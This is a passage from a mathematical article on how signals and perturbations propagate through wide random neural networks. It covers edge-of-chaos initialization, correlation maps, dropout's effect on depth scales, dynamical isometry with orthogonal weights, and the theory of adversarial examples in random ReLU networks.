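Small changes therefore keep their size at σ_w² = 2, but the signal is steady there only if the biases are zero. With σ_b² = 0.05, each layer would add 0.05 to the signal strength, so a signal of strength 1 would reach 6 after 100 layers. A perturbation that kept its size would shrink by a factor of about 2.4 relative to that signal. Hayou and colleagues proved that σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0 is the only combination that keeps the signal bounded and leaves the correlation of nearly equal inputs unchanged. For leaky ReLU with slope α for negative pre-activations, the only such combination is σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²) with zero biases, which gives σ_w² = 1.98 for α = 0.1.

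Hayou and colleagues note that He and colleagues had recommended the same initialization to keep the signal strength constant, without considering how the correlation between inputs changes. Both aims lead to the same weight variance because ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, so its output is always its slope times the pre-activation.

The phases of ReLU networks also differ from those of tanh networks. If σ_w² is below 2, the signal settles at σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2) and the outputs converge, as in the ordered phase of tanh. If σ_w² is above 2, the signal grows without limit. Without biases, it grows by the same factor as a small perturbation, so the distance between the original and perturbed signals grows but the angle between them does not. At the critical point, the network preserves the input's signal strength, whatever it is, so every strength is a fixed point. This is why Hayou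 and colleagues call the point a "weak" edge of chaos.

### How close to 1 the sensitivity must be

The mean-field result makes it possible to calculate how precisely a network must be set up. The root-mean-square sensitivity s equals √χ and is the factor by which one layer multiplies the size of a small perturbation. After L layers, the factor is s^L. For 100 layers, the results are:

| Sensitivity s | χ | Size after 100 layers, relative to the start |
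|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.01 | 1.020 | 2.7 times |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | about 14,000 times |

The last value applies only while the perturbation stays small. A perturbation that starts at a millionth of the signal's size could grow this much, but in a tanh network one that starts at 1 per cent could not.

The tolerance depends on how much growth or shrinkage is acceptable. To stay within a factor of ten, s^L must lie between 1/10 and 10, so s must lie between 10^(−1/L) and 10^(1/L). The next table gives this range for several depths and the corresponding weight variance for ReLU networks without biases.

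| Layers | Allowed sensitivity s | Allowed χ | Allowed σ_w² for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 to 1.259 | 0.63 to 1.58 | 1.26 to 3.17 |
| 30 | 0.926 to 1.080 | 0.86 to 1.17 | 1.72 to 2.33 |
| 100 | 0.977 to 1.023 | 0.955 to 1.047 | 1.91 to 2.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.9977 to 1.0023 | 0.995 to 1.005 | 1.991 to 2.009 |

A network with ten times as many layers needs its weight variance set roughly ten times as precisely. A 10-layer ReLU network tolerates a wide range of weight variances, but a 1,000-layer one needs a variance within half a per cent of 2.

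These limits apply to a layer's root-mean-square sensitivity, so some of its neurons can be much more sensitive than others. Layers can also differ in sensitivity, because only the product of their sensitivities matters. For example, a layer with a sensitivity of 1.1 and another with 0.909 together preserve the size of a small change.

A small input change roughly keeps its size over a wider range of weight variances in tanh networks than in ReLU networks of the same depth. With σ_b² = 0.05 and 100 layers, the change in a tanh network stays within a factor of ten of its original size for any σ_w² from about 1.56 to 2.00, because saturation offsets part of the effect of changing σ_w².

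In the infinite-width theory of tanh networks without biases, weights that are slightly too large change a perturbation's size much less than weights that are slightly too small. At σ_w² = 0.9, the signal dies out, every neuron ends up on the steepest part of its curve, and χ equals 0.9. A perturbation then shrinks to about half a per cent of its size in 100 layers. At σ_w² = 1.1, the signal settles at a strength that almost cancels the effect of the larger weights, so χ is only about 1.003 and the perturbation grows by roughly 15 per cent over 100 layers.

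### Depth scales

A depth scale expresses the distance from the edge of chaos as a number of layers. Since χ^ℓ equals e^(ℓ ln χ), the squared size of a perturbation changes by a factor of e, about 2.7, over

ξ = 1/|ln χ|

layers. The size itself takes twice as many layers to change by this factor. In the tanh networks with σ_b² = 0.05, ξ is 3.6 layers at σ_w² = 1 and 5.3 layers at σ_w² = 3. Near the edge, ξ is approximately 1/|1 − χ|, so χ = 0.99 gives about 100 layers and χ = 0.999 about 1,000. At the edge itself, ξ is infinite. A network of 100 layers keeps a perturbation within a factor of ten if ξ is at least 22 layers.

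*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) introduced two depth scales for random networks. ξ_q describes how quickly the strength of a single signal settles, and ξ_c describes how quickly the correlation between two signals approaches its final value. In the ordered phase, ξ_c is the ξ defined above. In the chaotic phase, the correlation approaches C* instead of 1, so the average product of the two inputs' slopes replaces the mean squared slope in the formula for ξ_c.

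The two scales can differ greatly. In the tanh network with σ_w² = 1.761 and σ_b² = 0.05, ξ_q is only about 1.5 layers, while ξ_c is infinite. The network quickly loses information about the input's strength but retains a small difference between two inputs. Poole and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations away from the edge, where signal strength typically settled in about 4 layers and correlations in about 20.

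Schoenholz and colleagues tested the formulas in two ways. They first applied the infinite-width equations for signal strength and correlation layer by layer, for weight variances from 0.1 to 3.0 and bias variances from 0.01 to 0.3, starting with two signals of strength 0.8 and correlation 0.6. Strength and correlation approached their final values exponentially over many orders of magnitude, and the fitted depth scales agreed well with the formulas, including the divergence of ξ_c at the edge. This confirms that the approximation near the fixed point is accurate, but it can't test the assumption of infinite width because the calculation doesn't simulate actual neurons.

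For the second test, they built random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and measured gradients on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A gradient measures how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. It is computed backwards through the layers, and in a network of constant width, each layer multiplies its mean square by χ, the same factor that applies to a small change travelling forwards. Gradients should therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

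The experiment confirmed this for weight variances between 1 and 4. The squared gradients changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, and the measured depth scales matched 1/|ln χ| except close to the edge. The paper attributes most of these deviations to the limited width, which is plausible because ln χ is so small near the edge that even minor random effects are large in comparison.

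Their derivation assumed that the backward pass uses weights independent of those in the forward pass, although real networks use the same weights in both. Caesar later proved that this assumption is unnecessary if the gradient at the output has a random direction. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so they stretch random vectors by the same factors on average.

Schoenholz and colleagues also found that a network can still learn up to a depth of a small multiple of ξ_c. Their theory excludes ReLU, because for some variances the signal in a ReLU network has no fixed point.

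### Creating a critical point by mixing activation functions

A network can be brought to a critical point by changing its mix of activation functions, as well as its variances. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, gave each neuron one of two activation functions at random and varied the proportion. In their main example, a fraction p of the neurons uses Swish and the rest use tanh. Swish, defined as z/(1 + e^(−z)), resembles ReLU for large positive or negative z but is smooth at zero, where ReLU has a kink.

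The networks have no biases, and the weight variance is set for each p so that an extremely weak signal keeps its strength. A pure tanh network weakens stronger signals because tanh flattens, and their strength falls roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. A pure Swish network strengthens them because Swish's average slope increases with the signal. At some mixture, the two effects should cancel.

The calculation needs only the next term in the mean squared output. For a weak signal of strength q, tanh gives q − 2q² and Swish gives q/4 + (3/16)q². Each neuron uses only one of the functions, so the layer average is a weighted average without any products of tanh and Swish. The q² terms cancel when

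(3/16)p − 2(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 32/35, or about 0.91. The corresponding weight variance is 35/11, or about 3.2. If every neuron instead used a blend of the two functions, products of tanh and Swish would enter the average and the critical fraction would no longer follow from such a simple equation.

Stronger inputs lower the critical fraction, p_c. Lesser and Chowdhury simulated networks with 20 layers of 500 neurons and inputs of variance 1, using 20 random networks for each mixture. Signal strength stayed constant with depth at p ≈ 0.83, fell with less Swish and rose with more. The transition became sharper in deeper networks, and the depth needed to notice a deviation from the critical mixture grew in proportion to 1/|p − p_c|.

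They also followed small perturbations at right angles to the signal. Near p = 0.83, the growth factor stayed close to 1 in every layer. The Lyapunov exponent, which equals ½ ln χ when the signal is steady, changed sign near the same mixture. It was negative (ordered) in networks with more tanh and positive (chaotic) in networks with more Swish.

Constant signal strength and χ = 1 are separate conditions, however, and this mixture meets them at slightly different values of p. At a signal variance of 1, the infinite-width formulas give a constant signal at p ≈ 0.85 and χ = 1 at p ≈ 0.81. The simulated value lies between them. At p = 0.83, the formulas give χ ≈ 1.04, so a perturbation's size grows by about 50 per cent over 20 layers but sevenfold over 100. The mixture therefore behaves much like ReLU at its critical point, but a very deep network would need further adjustment to preserve small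 changes.

Mixing works only if one function weakens signals and the other strengthens them. ReLU does neither, because its mean squared output is exactly proportional to q. When ReLU is mixed with tanh or Swish, nothing cancels the other function's q² term, so the only critical network is one made entirely of ReLU neurons.

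## Differences that are not small: compression, saturation and noise

At the edge of chaos, a tiny change keeps its size through any number of wide layers. A larger change shrinks there, even though χ equals 1. In the chaotic phase, a growing change eventually stops growing. Both effects follow from the correlation map, which holds for differences of any size.

### The correlation map

Suppose two inputs have signals that have settled at the steady strength q*, with correlation C. In a very wide network, their correlation in the next layer is

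f(C) = (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u and u′ are Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation C. If the inputs are identical, they stay identical, so f(1) = 1.

The slope of this map is f′(C) = σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)], where the expectation is the average over neurons of the activation function's slope for the first input times its slope for the second. At C = 1 the two slopes are equal, so the product is a squared slope and f′(1) is the growth factor χ. Further from C = 1, many neurons are on a steep part of the curve for one input and a flat part for the other. The average product is then smaller than the mean squared slope, so χ overstates how much of the difference remains.

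At the edge of chaos, the graph of f touches the line f(C) = C at C = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. *Dropout Universality* expresses f as a sum of powers of C with no negative coefficients, so between 0 and 1 the graph is either straight or bends upwards. In the tanh network at the edge with σ_w² = 1.761 and σ_b² = 0.05, one layer raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.529 and 0.9 to 0.9015, but 0.99 only to 0.99002. According to Hayou and colleagues, only linear activation functions leave every correlation unchanged, and a network built from them can compute only linear functions.

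### Compression on the edge of chaos

For nearly equal inputs it is easier to follow the decorrelation ε = 1 − C. The size of the difference relative to the signal is √(2ε), so ε = 0.5 means that the difference is as large as the signal itself. For smooth activation functions, expanding the map around C = 1 gives

ε(ℓ+1) = χ ε(ℓ) − κ ε(ℓ)², with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(u)²]

Here φ″ is the rate at which the slope of φ changes, so κ measures how strongly the neurons' activation functions curve over the range that the signal covers. At χ = 1 the first term preserves ε, and only the second changes it. If ε changes little in each layer, this rule means that 1/ε grows by κ per layer, and therefore

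ε(ℓ) = ε₀ / (1 + κ ε₀ ℓ)

Caesar calls this process the compression of input similarities. Once κε₀ℓ is much larger than 1, ε is close to 1/(κℓ) whatever its starting value. In the tanh example, where κ is 0.162, a pair of unrelated inputs and a pair with correlation 0.5 both reach a correlation of about 0.94 after 100 layers, so it is hard to tell from the outputs which pair was more alike.

ReLU needs a separate calculation because its slope jumps at zero. Its map at the critical point, which Hayou and colleagues derived in closed form, is

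f(C) = C/2 + (C arcsin C + √(1 − C²))/π

Its slope is twice the share of neurons that are active for both inputs. The second derivative becomes infinite at C = 1, so the expansion with an ε² term fails. The loss comes from the neurons that cross the kink. Their share is proportional to √ε, and the squared difference at each of them is proportional to ε, so the loss per layer is proportional to ε^(3/2):

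ε(ℓ+1) = ε(ℓ) − 0.300 ε(ℓ)^(3/2)

The exact coefficient is 2√2/(3π). Solving this rule in the same way gives

ε(ℓ) = ε₀ / (1 + 0.150 √ε₀ ℓ)²

which approaches 9π²/(2ℓ²), or about 44/ℓ², in deep networks. The table applies both laws to 100 layers, with every size given relative to the signal.

| Difference at the start | Tanh, after 100 layers | ReLU, after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.086 |
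| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The laws are approximations for small ε, but they are close even in the first row, where the full maps give 0.34 for tanh and 0.083 for ReLU. A difference of one part in a million survives in both networks. A difference of 1 per cent would halve after about 940 layers of ReLU and about 370,000 layers of tanh. Networks at the edge of chaos therefore preserve a small change to a photograph much better than they preserve the difference between two unrelated photographs.

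Smoothness alone does not guarantee the slower compression. Caesar notes that with Swish and the similar function GELU, a weak steady signal on the edge is unstable, so in a deep network the signal drifts to a large strength, where these functions behave like ReLU.

### Where to sit on the edge

How fast a tanh network compresses differences depends on its position on the edge of chaos. Near the start of the line, κ is about 2q*², so a weaker signal means slower compression. But a weaker signal also makes the network closer to linear, because it stays on the straight part of the tanh curve. The best position therefore balances slow compression against nonlinearity, and it depends on the network's depth.

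Hayou and colleagues proved that for tanh and similar functions on the edge, no correlation can change by more than κ in one layer. They proposed choosing the bias variance so that κL ≈ 1, where L is the number of layers. They then searched for the σ_b that gave tanh networks the best accuracy on handwritten digits. The best values were 0.080 for 30 layers and 0.020 for 200 layers, compared with 0.071 and 0.022 from the rule.

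Caesar looked for the point at which compression begins to destroy information. He sent 128 pairs of inputs, with decorrelations from 0.001 to 1, through the same random tanh network and estimated how much information the output decorrelations carried about the original ones. The noise in this estimate comes from the network's limited width. The information stayed the same at first as he moved along the edge towards stronger signals, then began to fall when total compression reached about one nat. One nat of compression shrinks the ratio between the largest and smallest decorrelations by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so the thousandfold range in this experiment would shrink to about 370-fold.

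One nat corresponds to κL ≈ 2, so the tanh network with κ = 0.162 reaches this limit after about 12 layers. To stay within it, a 32-layer network needs a weaker steady signal of q* = 0.31, which in the infinite-width theory means σ_w² ≈ 1.47 and σ_b² ≈ 0.013. The required q* falls to 0.14 for 96 layers, and in very deep networks it is proportional to 1/√L.

The limit of one nat was measured rather than derived, and the estimate of information treats all scatter as Gaussian noise. But Hayou and colleagues used another route to reach a rule that differs from this limit by only a factor of about two. Caesar's own training runs also gave the best accuracy between 0.5 and 1 nat.

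ReLU networks don't offer this choice, because their edge of chaos is a single point. Over the same range of decorrelations, the ReLU map reaches one nat of compression within four layers. In Caesar's measurements, tanh networks on the edge transmitted 1.3 to 4.6 times as many bits about similarity as ReLU networks. Caesar proposes using a leaky ReLU with a slope for negative pre-activations large enough to keep the total compression across all layers at one nat.

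### Saturation in the chaotic phase

If χ is above 1, a small difference grows until the curvature of the map stops it. For a change of one part in a million to become as large as the signal, its squared size must grow by a factor of 10¹². At χ = 1.1 this takes ln(10¹²)/ln(1.1), or about 290 layers. A change of 1 per cent takes about 97. So even in a chaotic network, a very small change can cross 100 layers without becoming large, although at this χ its size grows more than a hundredfold.

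Growth slows as the difference approaches its final level. In a tanh network with σ_b² = 0.05, χ reaches 1.1 at σ_w² ≈ 2.3. The final correlation C* is then about 0.54, which corresponds to a difference of about 96 per cent of the signal's size.

Close to the edge the final level is much lower. Setting ε(ℓ+1) equal to ε(ℓ) in the rule for smooth functions gives

ε* ≈ (χ − 1)/κ

With the same bias variance and χ = 1.01, ε* is about 0.06, which corresponds to a difference of about 35 per cent of the signal. Smaller differences grow towards this level and larger ones shrink towards it, so a slightly chaotic network makes its representations of two similar photographs less alike and those of two very different photographs more alike.

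### Noise removes the critical point

Dropout, a common training technique, breaks the assumption made so far that identical inputs stay identical. In each pass through the network, it sets randomly chosen neuron outputs to zero and enlarges the others to keep the average unchanged. Two passes of the same photograph then differ because different neurons are set to zero.

Schoenholz and colleagues showed that any amount of dropout removes the critical point. For a single input, dropout only acts like a slightly larger weight variance. When two passes are compared, it lowers the correlation map, so that f(1) = 1 − h with h > 0. Perfect correlation is then no longer a fixed point, and the depth scale ξ_c, which diverges at the edge of chaos without noise, stays finite at every weight variance. This happens because each pass drops an independently selected set of neurons. If both passes dropped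 the same neurons, identical inputs would remain identical.

*Dropout Universality* calculates where the correlation settles instead, and how quickly. For smooth activation functions near the edge, its result amounts to

ξ_c ≈ 1/√((χ − 1)² + 4κh)

In the tanh example, 1 per cent dropout gives h ≈ 0.009 and a depth scale of about 13 layers. In the full map, the depth scale is about 15 layers, and two passes of the same input settle at a correlation of roughly 0.77. Tuning χ precisely then achieves little, because the noise term dominates whenever χ is within about 0.08 of 1. For ReLU at its usual weight variance, the same amount of dropout gives a final correlation of about 0.90 and a depth scale of only about 6 layers.

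Cutting dropout tenfold makes the depth scale only about 3.2 times longer for smooth functions and 2.2 times longer for ReLU, because the scale varies as h^(−1/2) and h^(−1/3) respectively. In the paper's simulations of a 12-layer ReLU network, the correlations between different photographs followed the predicted curves at initialization. With 0.1 per cent dropout, the average correlation at the last layer was 0.90, because 12 layers were too few to reach the predicted final value of 0.98. After 35 rounds of training it had fallen to 0.76, so the prediction holds only for the untrained network.

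Schoenholz and colleagues also used dropout to test whether gradient size or ξ_c limits the depth at which networks can train. Dropout keeps the size of gradients almost stable near the critical point of the network without dropout, but it makes ξ_c finite. If only gradient size mattered, very deep networks would still train. In their experiments on handwritten digits, even 1 per cent dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ_c predicted which networks would train. Their networks without dropout had trained at depths up to about six times ξ_c. For the ξ_c of 15 layers calculated above, that gives 90 layers, close to the observed limit.

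Because of the square root in the formula for ξ_c, doubling the dropout in a layer less than doubles the harm to propagation. A fixed total of dropout therefore does less damage when concentrated in a few layers than when spread evenly over all of them. The propagation theory gives no reason to prefer particular layers, but *Dropout Universality* argues for the first ones because noise added early reaches more of the network. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, moving a block of three dropout layers from the input end to the output end raised the test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 39.5 per cent. This supports early placement in that network, but it does not show that propagation is the cause.

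### When different inputs give nearly independent outputs

The loss of similarity is useful for some purposes. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to understand the inner workings of AI models, has proposed a "computational no-coincidence conjecture". Roughly, the conjecture is that if a random circuit has an extremely unlikely property, there is a short, checkable explanation for it.

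The original version concerns random reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output, so one would expect about 2ⁿ cases, and a circuit with none is extraordinarily rare. The conjecture is that some efficient checking program accepts an explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits. If it is true, rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure in a circuit, rather than sometimes occurring for no reason that anyone could check efficiently.

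The property is rare only because the outputs for different inputs are almost independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, studied when random neural networks have this near-independence. They considered wide networks without biases, gave all inputs a signal strength of 1 and set the weight variance to 1/E[φ(u)²], which keeps the strength at 1. They found that the correlation between any two inputs that are not multiples of each other tends to zero exactly when the activation function φ is nonlinear and its average output E[φ(u)] is zero.

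The reason lies at the other end of the correlation map. For two unrelated inputs, the next correlation is

f(0) = E[φ(u)]² / E[φ(u)²]

If an activation function's average output is not zero, its outputs for all inputs share a component, which the next layer's weights pass on as they would a common bias. For ReLU, f(0) is 1/π, so two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, and the correlation climbs towards 1 in later layers. GELU also has a non-zero average. Tanh has an average of zero, and subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, from ReLU's output gives it a zero average too.

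An upward-bending map with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 must have a slope greater than 1 at C = 1, so these networks are always chaotic. For tanh, the weight variance is 2.54 and χ is 1.18. Nearly equal inputs separate at that rate, but once the correlation is small, it falls by only about 7 per cent per layer. Subtracting a constant from ReLU doesn't change its slope, but the weights must be larger to maintain the signal strength, which moves the network from the critical point to χ = 1.47.

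Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. A network has the property in question if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. They take no position on whether this version is true, but the property as stated is not rare. Each input has a chance of exactly 2⁻ⁿ of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is 1. If the outputs for different inputs were nearly independent, about 37 per cent of networks would have the property, which is incompatible with rejecting 99 per cent of networks. Requiring only a fixed half of the entries to be negative would raise the expected number to 2^(n/2) and make the property rare again.

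Two differences from reversible circuits would remain. A tanh network without biases gives exactly opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so the inputs come in dependent pairs. The result also relies on an approximation for wide networks, and it shows only that the remaining dependence shrinks as a power of the width, whereas in reversible circuits the dependence is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson note that matching this may require exponentially wide networks.

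## Typical and worst-case directions of change

The growth factor χ describes what happens to a perturbation in a random direction, but other directions can behave very differently. Even at χ = 1, a deep network with Gaussian weights enlarges changes in a few directions many times over and almost erases them in most others. Someone who knows the weights can reverse the sign of the network's output with a change far smaller than the input.

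### The singular values of one layer

A square matrix with N rows has N principal directions at right angles to one another. It multiplies the length of a change along each of them by a fixed factor, the singular value s_i, and the resulting changes are again at right angles. If a perturbation of length 1 has component c_i along the i-th principal direction, the matrix turns it into a perturbation with squared length

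s_1² c_1² + s_2² c_2² + ⋯ + s_N² c_N²

For an input change of length 1 in a random direction, each c_i² is 1/N on average, so the expected squared length of the output change is the mean of the squared singular values. This mean is χ for one layer and χ^L for a network of L layers.

A layer's singular values can vary widely even when their mean square is 1. One example is a very wide layer of linear neurons with Gaussian weights and σ_w² = 1. Its singular values lie between 0 and 2, with density √(4 − s²)/π, according to a formula that Pennington and colleagues give for linear networks of any depth. About 39 per cent of them exceed 1, and about 6 per cent are below 0.1. The layer therefore nearly doubles a change in some directions and nearly erases it in others, while a change in a random direction keeps its size.

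### How the spread grows with depth

The layers have independent weights, so a change that one layer has enlarged reaches the next layer as a mixture of directions, and that layer shrinks some of them. The largest squared singular value of L layers is therefore (L+1)^(L+1)/L^L, or about 2.72 L in deep networks, rather than the 4^L it would be if all layers enlarged the same directions most. The next table applies this formula to infinitely wide linear networks with χ = 1.

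| Layers | Largest singular value | Median singular value | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.03 | 15% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3% |

After 100 layers, a change along the median direction is far too small to register in 32-bit arithmetic. A random perturbation still keeps its size because it has a small component along every principal direction, and growth along 3 per cent of them offsets shrinkage along the rest. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, 3 per cent is about 300 directions, enough for the average to be fairly reliable.

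The pattern also holds for many non-Gaussian weights. In *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, Hanin and Jiang (2025) proved that when L random matrices are multiplied without activation functions, and both L and the matrices are large, the squared singular values of the product, each raised to the power 1/L, are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The median squared singular value is therefore about (1/2)^L. The proof allows matrix size and depth to grow at any relative rate. It requires only that the entries be independent and have mean zero, the right variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. The last condition excludes matrices whose weights can take only a few values, such as 1 and −1. Such a matrix has a tiny chance of erasing almost every direction, and in an extremely long product this eventually happens.

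*On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for matrix products that also contain random on/off gates, as in ReLU networks. At a fixed depth and large width, the largest singular value is the same for many non-Gaussian weight distributions as for Gaussian weights.

### Calculating the spectrum with free probability

Nonlinear networks have a second source of spread, because the activation function passes on changes more strongly at some neurons than at others. Pennington and colleagues calculated the combined effect with free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with large random matrices. Its central concept is freeness, which is for such matrices what independence is for ordinary random numbers. Roughly, two large matrices are free if the principal directions of one are unrelated to those of the other. *Correlation flow governs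 learning at criticality* (2026) also uses freeness, to compare a network's Jacobians at two different inputs.

The calculation starts from the averages m_1, m_2 and so on, where m_k is the mean of the k-th power of the squared singular values. These averages define a function M(z) = m_1/z + m_2/z² + ⋯, and its inverse M⁻¹ gives the S-transform:

S(z) = (1 + z) / (z M⁻¹(z))

The S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms. A network's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices W and slope matrices D, so its S-transform is (S_W S_D)^L if all L layers have the same statistics. Inverting this transform gives the full distribution of the Jacobian's singular values.

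The mean and variance require only the first two terms of the S-transform:

S(z) = (1/m_1)(1 − v z + ⋯), with v = m_2/m_1² − 1

Here v is the variance of the squared singular values divided by the square of their mean. When S-transforms are multiplied, the means m_1 multiply and the relative variances v add. For L layers this gives a mean of χ^L and a relative variance of

v_J = L (v_W + v_D)

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derived an equivalent formula in which the weights contribute a term v_W, equal to 1 for Gaussian weights. The activation function contributes v_D = E[φ′(z)⁴]/E[φ′(z)²]² − 1, which measures how unequal the squared slopes are. Neither term can be negative, so at χ = 1 the variance of the squared singular values grows in proportion to depth unless both are zero.

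The method treats the slopes as unrelated to the weights, although the weights in earlier layers determine which neurons are active. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri justified this for ReLU in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). They proved that, at any fixed non-zero input, replacing the pattern of active neurons with independent coin flips leaves the distribution of the output's gradient unchanged. Pennington and colleagues also found excellent agreement between the calculated distributions and simulations of linear, ReLU and hard tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer.

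### Dynamical isometry and orthogonal weights

A network has dynamical isometry if all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1. Such a network roughly preserves the length of every small perturbation and the angles between perturbations.

Orthogonal weights eliminate the spread that Gaussian weights cause. The columns of an orthogonal matrix have length 1 and are at right angles, so the matrix rotates or reflects a perturbation without changing its length. For a random network, one draws each weight matrix uniformly from all orthogonal matrices and multiplies it by σ_w. The singular values of the scaled matrix all equal σ_w, so v_W is zero. In a linear network with σ_w = 1, the whole Jacobian is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal, so the network has perfect dynamical isometry at any depth.

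With a nonlinear activation function, the result also depends on v_D. The table gives the variance of the squared singular values after 100 layers, calculated from the formula above for very wide networks at χ = 1.

| Activation function | σ_w² | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Tanh, weak signal | 1.05 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Tanh, stronger signal | 1.76 | 134 | 34 |
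| ReLU | 2 | 200 | 100 |

Tanh is nearly isometric when the signal is weak, because nearly all neurons are then on the steep, almost straight part of the curve. For small signal strength q*, v_D is about 8q*². A network can therefore keep the variance constant as its depth L grows if q* shrinks in proportion to 1/√L. Limiting the compression of differences between inputs requires the same scaling, because both effects come from the curvature of tanh.

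With Gaussian weights, weakening the signal barely reduces the variance, because the weights alone contribute 100. The 2018 paper proves that, for activation functions with slope 1 at zero, the variance can stay bounded as depth increases only if the weights are orthogonal up to an overall scale. This follows from the addition rule, because any fixed spread in the weight matrices adds the same positive amount to the variance at every layer.

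Changes in some directions can disappear even when the variance is small. Pennington and colleagues calculated the distribution of singular values in very deep networks with orthogonal weights, where the signal weakens just enough to keep the variance at 1/4. For smooth functions such as the error function, which has an S shape like tanh, all singular values lie between 0.57 and 1.56. For hard tanh, three quarters of them equal 1.13, and the rest are spread between 0 and 0.82. A change in the first group never reaches a saturated neuron, so it grows slightly at every layer. A change in the second group loses part of its length whenever it reaches saturated neurons, and in some directions it loses nearly all of it.

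### ReLU and ways round its limitation

Weakening the signal does not help ReLU, because half the neurons are inactive at any signal strength. The value of v_D for ReLU is always 1. A single ReLU layer with orthogonal weights erases any change confined to inactive neurons, which amounts to half of all directions. After 100 such layers, the largest singular value is 16.4, almost the same as in a linear network with Gaussian weights.

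One remedy is to move the kink away from zero. The 2018 paper considers a shifted ReLU that equals z for z above −1/2 and −1/2 otherwise. When the signal is weak, almost every neuron is on the sloping part, so this function can approach isometry with orthogonal weights. Swish can do so as well.

Burkholz and Dubatovka left ReLU unchanged and arranged the weights so that neurons work in pairs. They drew a matrix W_0 of half the usual width and built each layer's weight matrix from four blocks:

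W = [ W_0, −W_0 ; −W_0, W_0 ]

The two neurons in a pair have opposite pre-activations, h and −h. ReLU passes on whichever is positive, and the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. Since ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) = h, the pair passes on h unchanged. An orthogonal W_0 then gives perfect dynamical isometry for the values h.

The arrangement halves the number of independent values in each layer and makes the untrained network a linear function. It also keeps the network from compressing differences between inputs, as ordinary ReLU networks unavoidably do. The network can still learn nonlinear functions because training adjusts all the weights separately. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, with up to 10 hidden layers, these networks consistently reached higher accuracy than networks with the usual independent Gaussian weights.

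### How a tiny change can flip the output

Dynamical isometry does not protect a network against deliberately chosen changes when the output is a single number. For example, the sign of the linear function f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i can decide between two classes, where the d inputs have size 1 and the random weights have variance 1/d. The d terms have random signs and largely cancel, so the output is typically about 1 in magnitude.

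As with a single neuron's pre-activation, a perturbation proportional to the weights makes all the contributions add up. The length needed to bring the output to zero is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of the output's derivatives with respect to the inputs. Both quantities are about 1, whereas the input has length √d. The relative size of the change is therefore about

|f(x)| / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖x‖) ≈ 1/√d

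For an image of 10,000 pixels this is 1 per cent, and a slightly larger change flips the sign. The effect comes entirely from aligning the perturbation with the gradient, so no layer has to enlarge anything. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

The same argument works for a ReLU network if its gradient stays nearly constant over the distance needed to flip the sign. The gradient changes when neurons switch on or off, so this needs proof. Bartlett and colleagues proved it for random ReLU networks without biases and with a fixed number of layers. For any fixed non-zero input, with probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output and leaves its magnitude at least as large as before. The length of this step, relative to the input, is at most

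c √(ln(1/δ)/d)

where c depends only on the number of layers.

The theorem allows layers of very different widths, as long as the narrowest is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. Earlier proofs covered only two-layer networks and networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. But c grows exponentially with depth, and the required power is 240 times the number of hidden layers in the detailed proof. If the unspecified constant in the condition is at least 1, even a network with one hidden layer would need a width with hundreds of digits. The theorem therefore applies in the limit of very wide networks and guarantees nothing for networks of practical size. Bartlett and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found the same effect in real multi-layer ReLU networks.

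### Bottleneck layers and the role of depth

In their proof, Bartlett and colleagues have to show that the gradient changes little at every point within a certain distance of the input. They split the change into one term for each layer. Each term combines the neurons that switch in a layer with the parts of the network before and after that layer.

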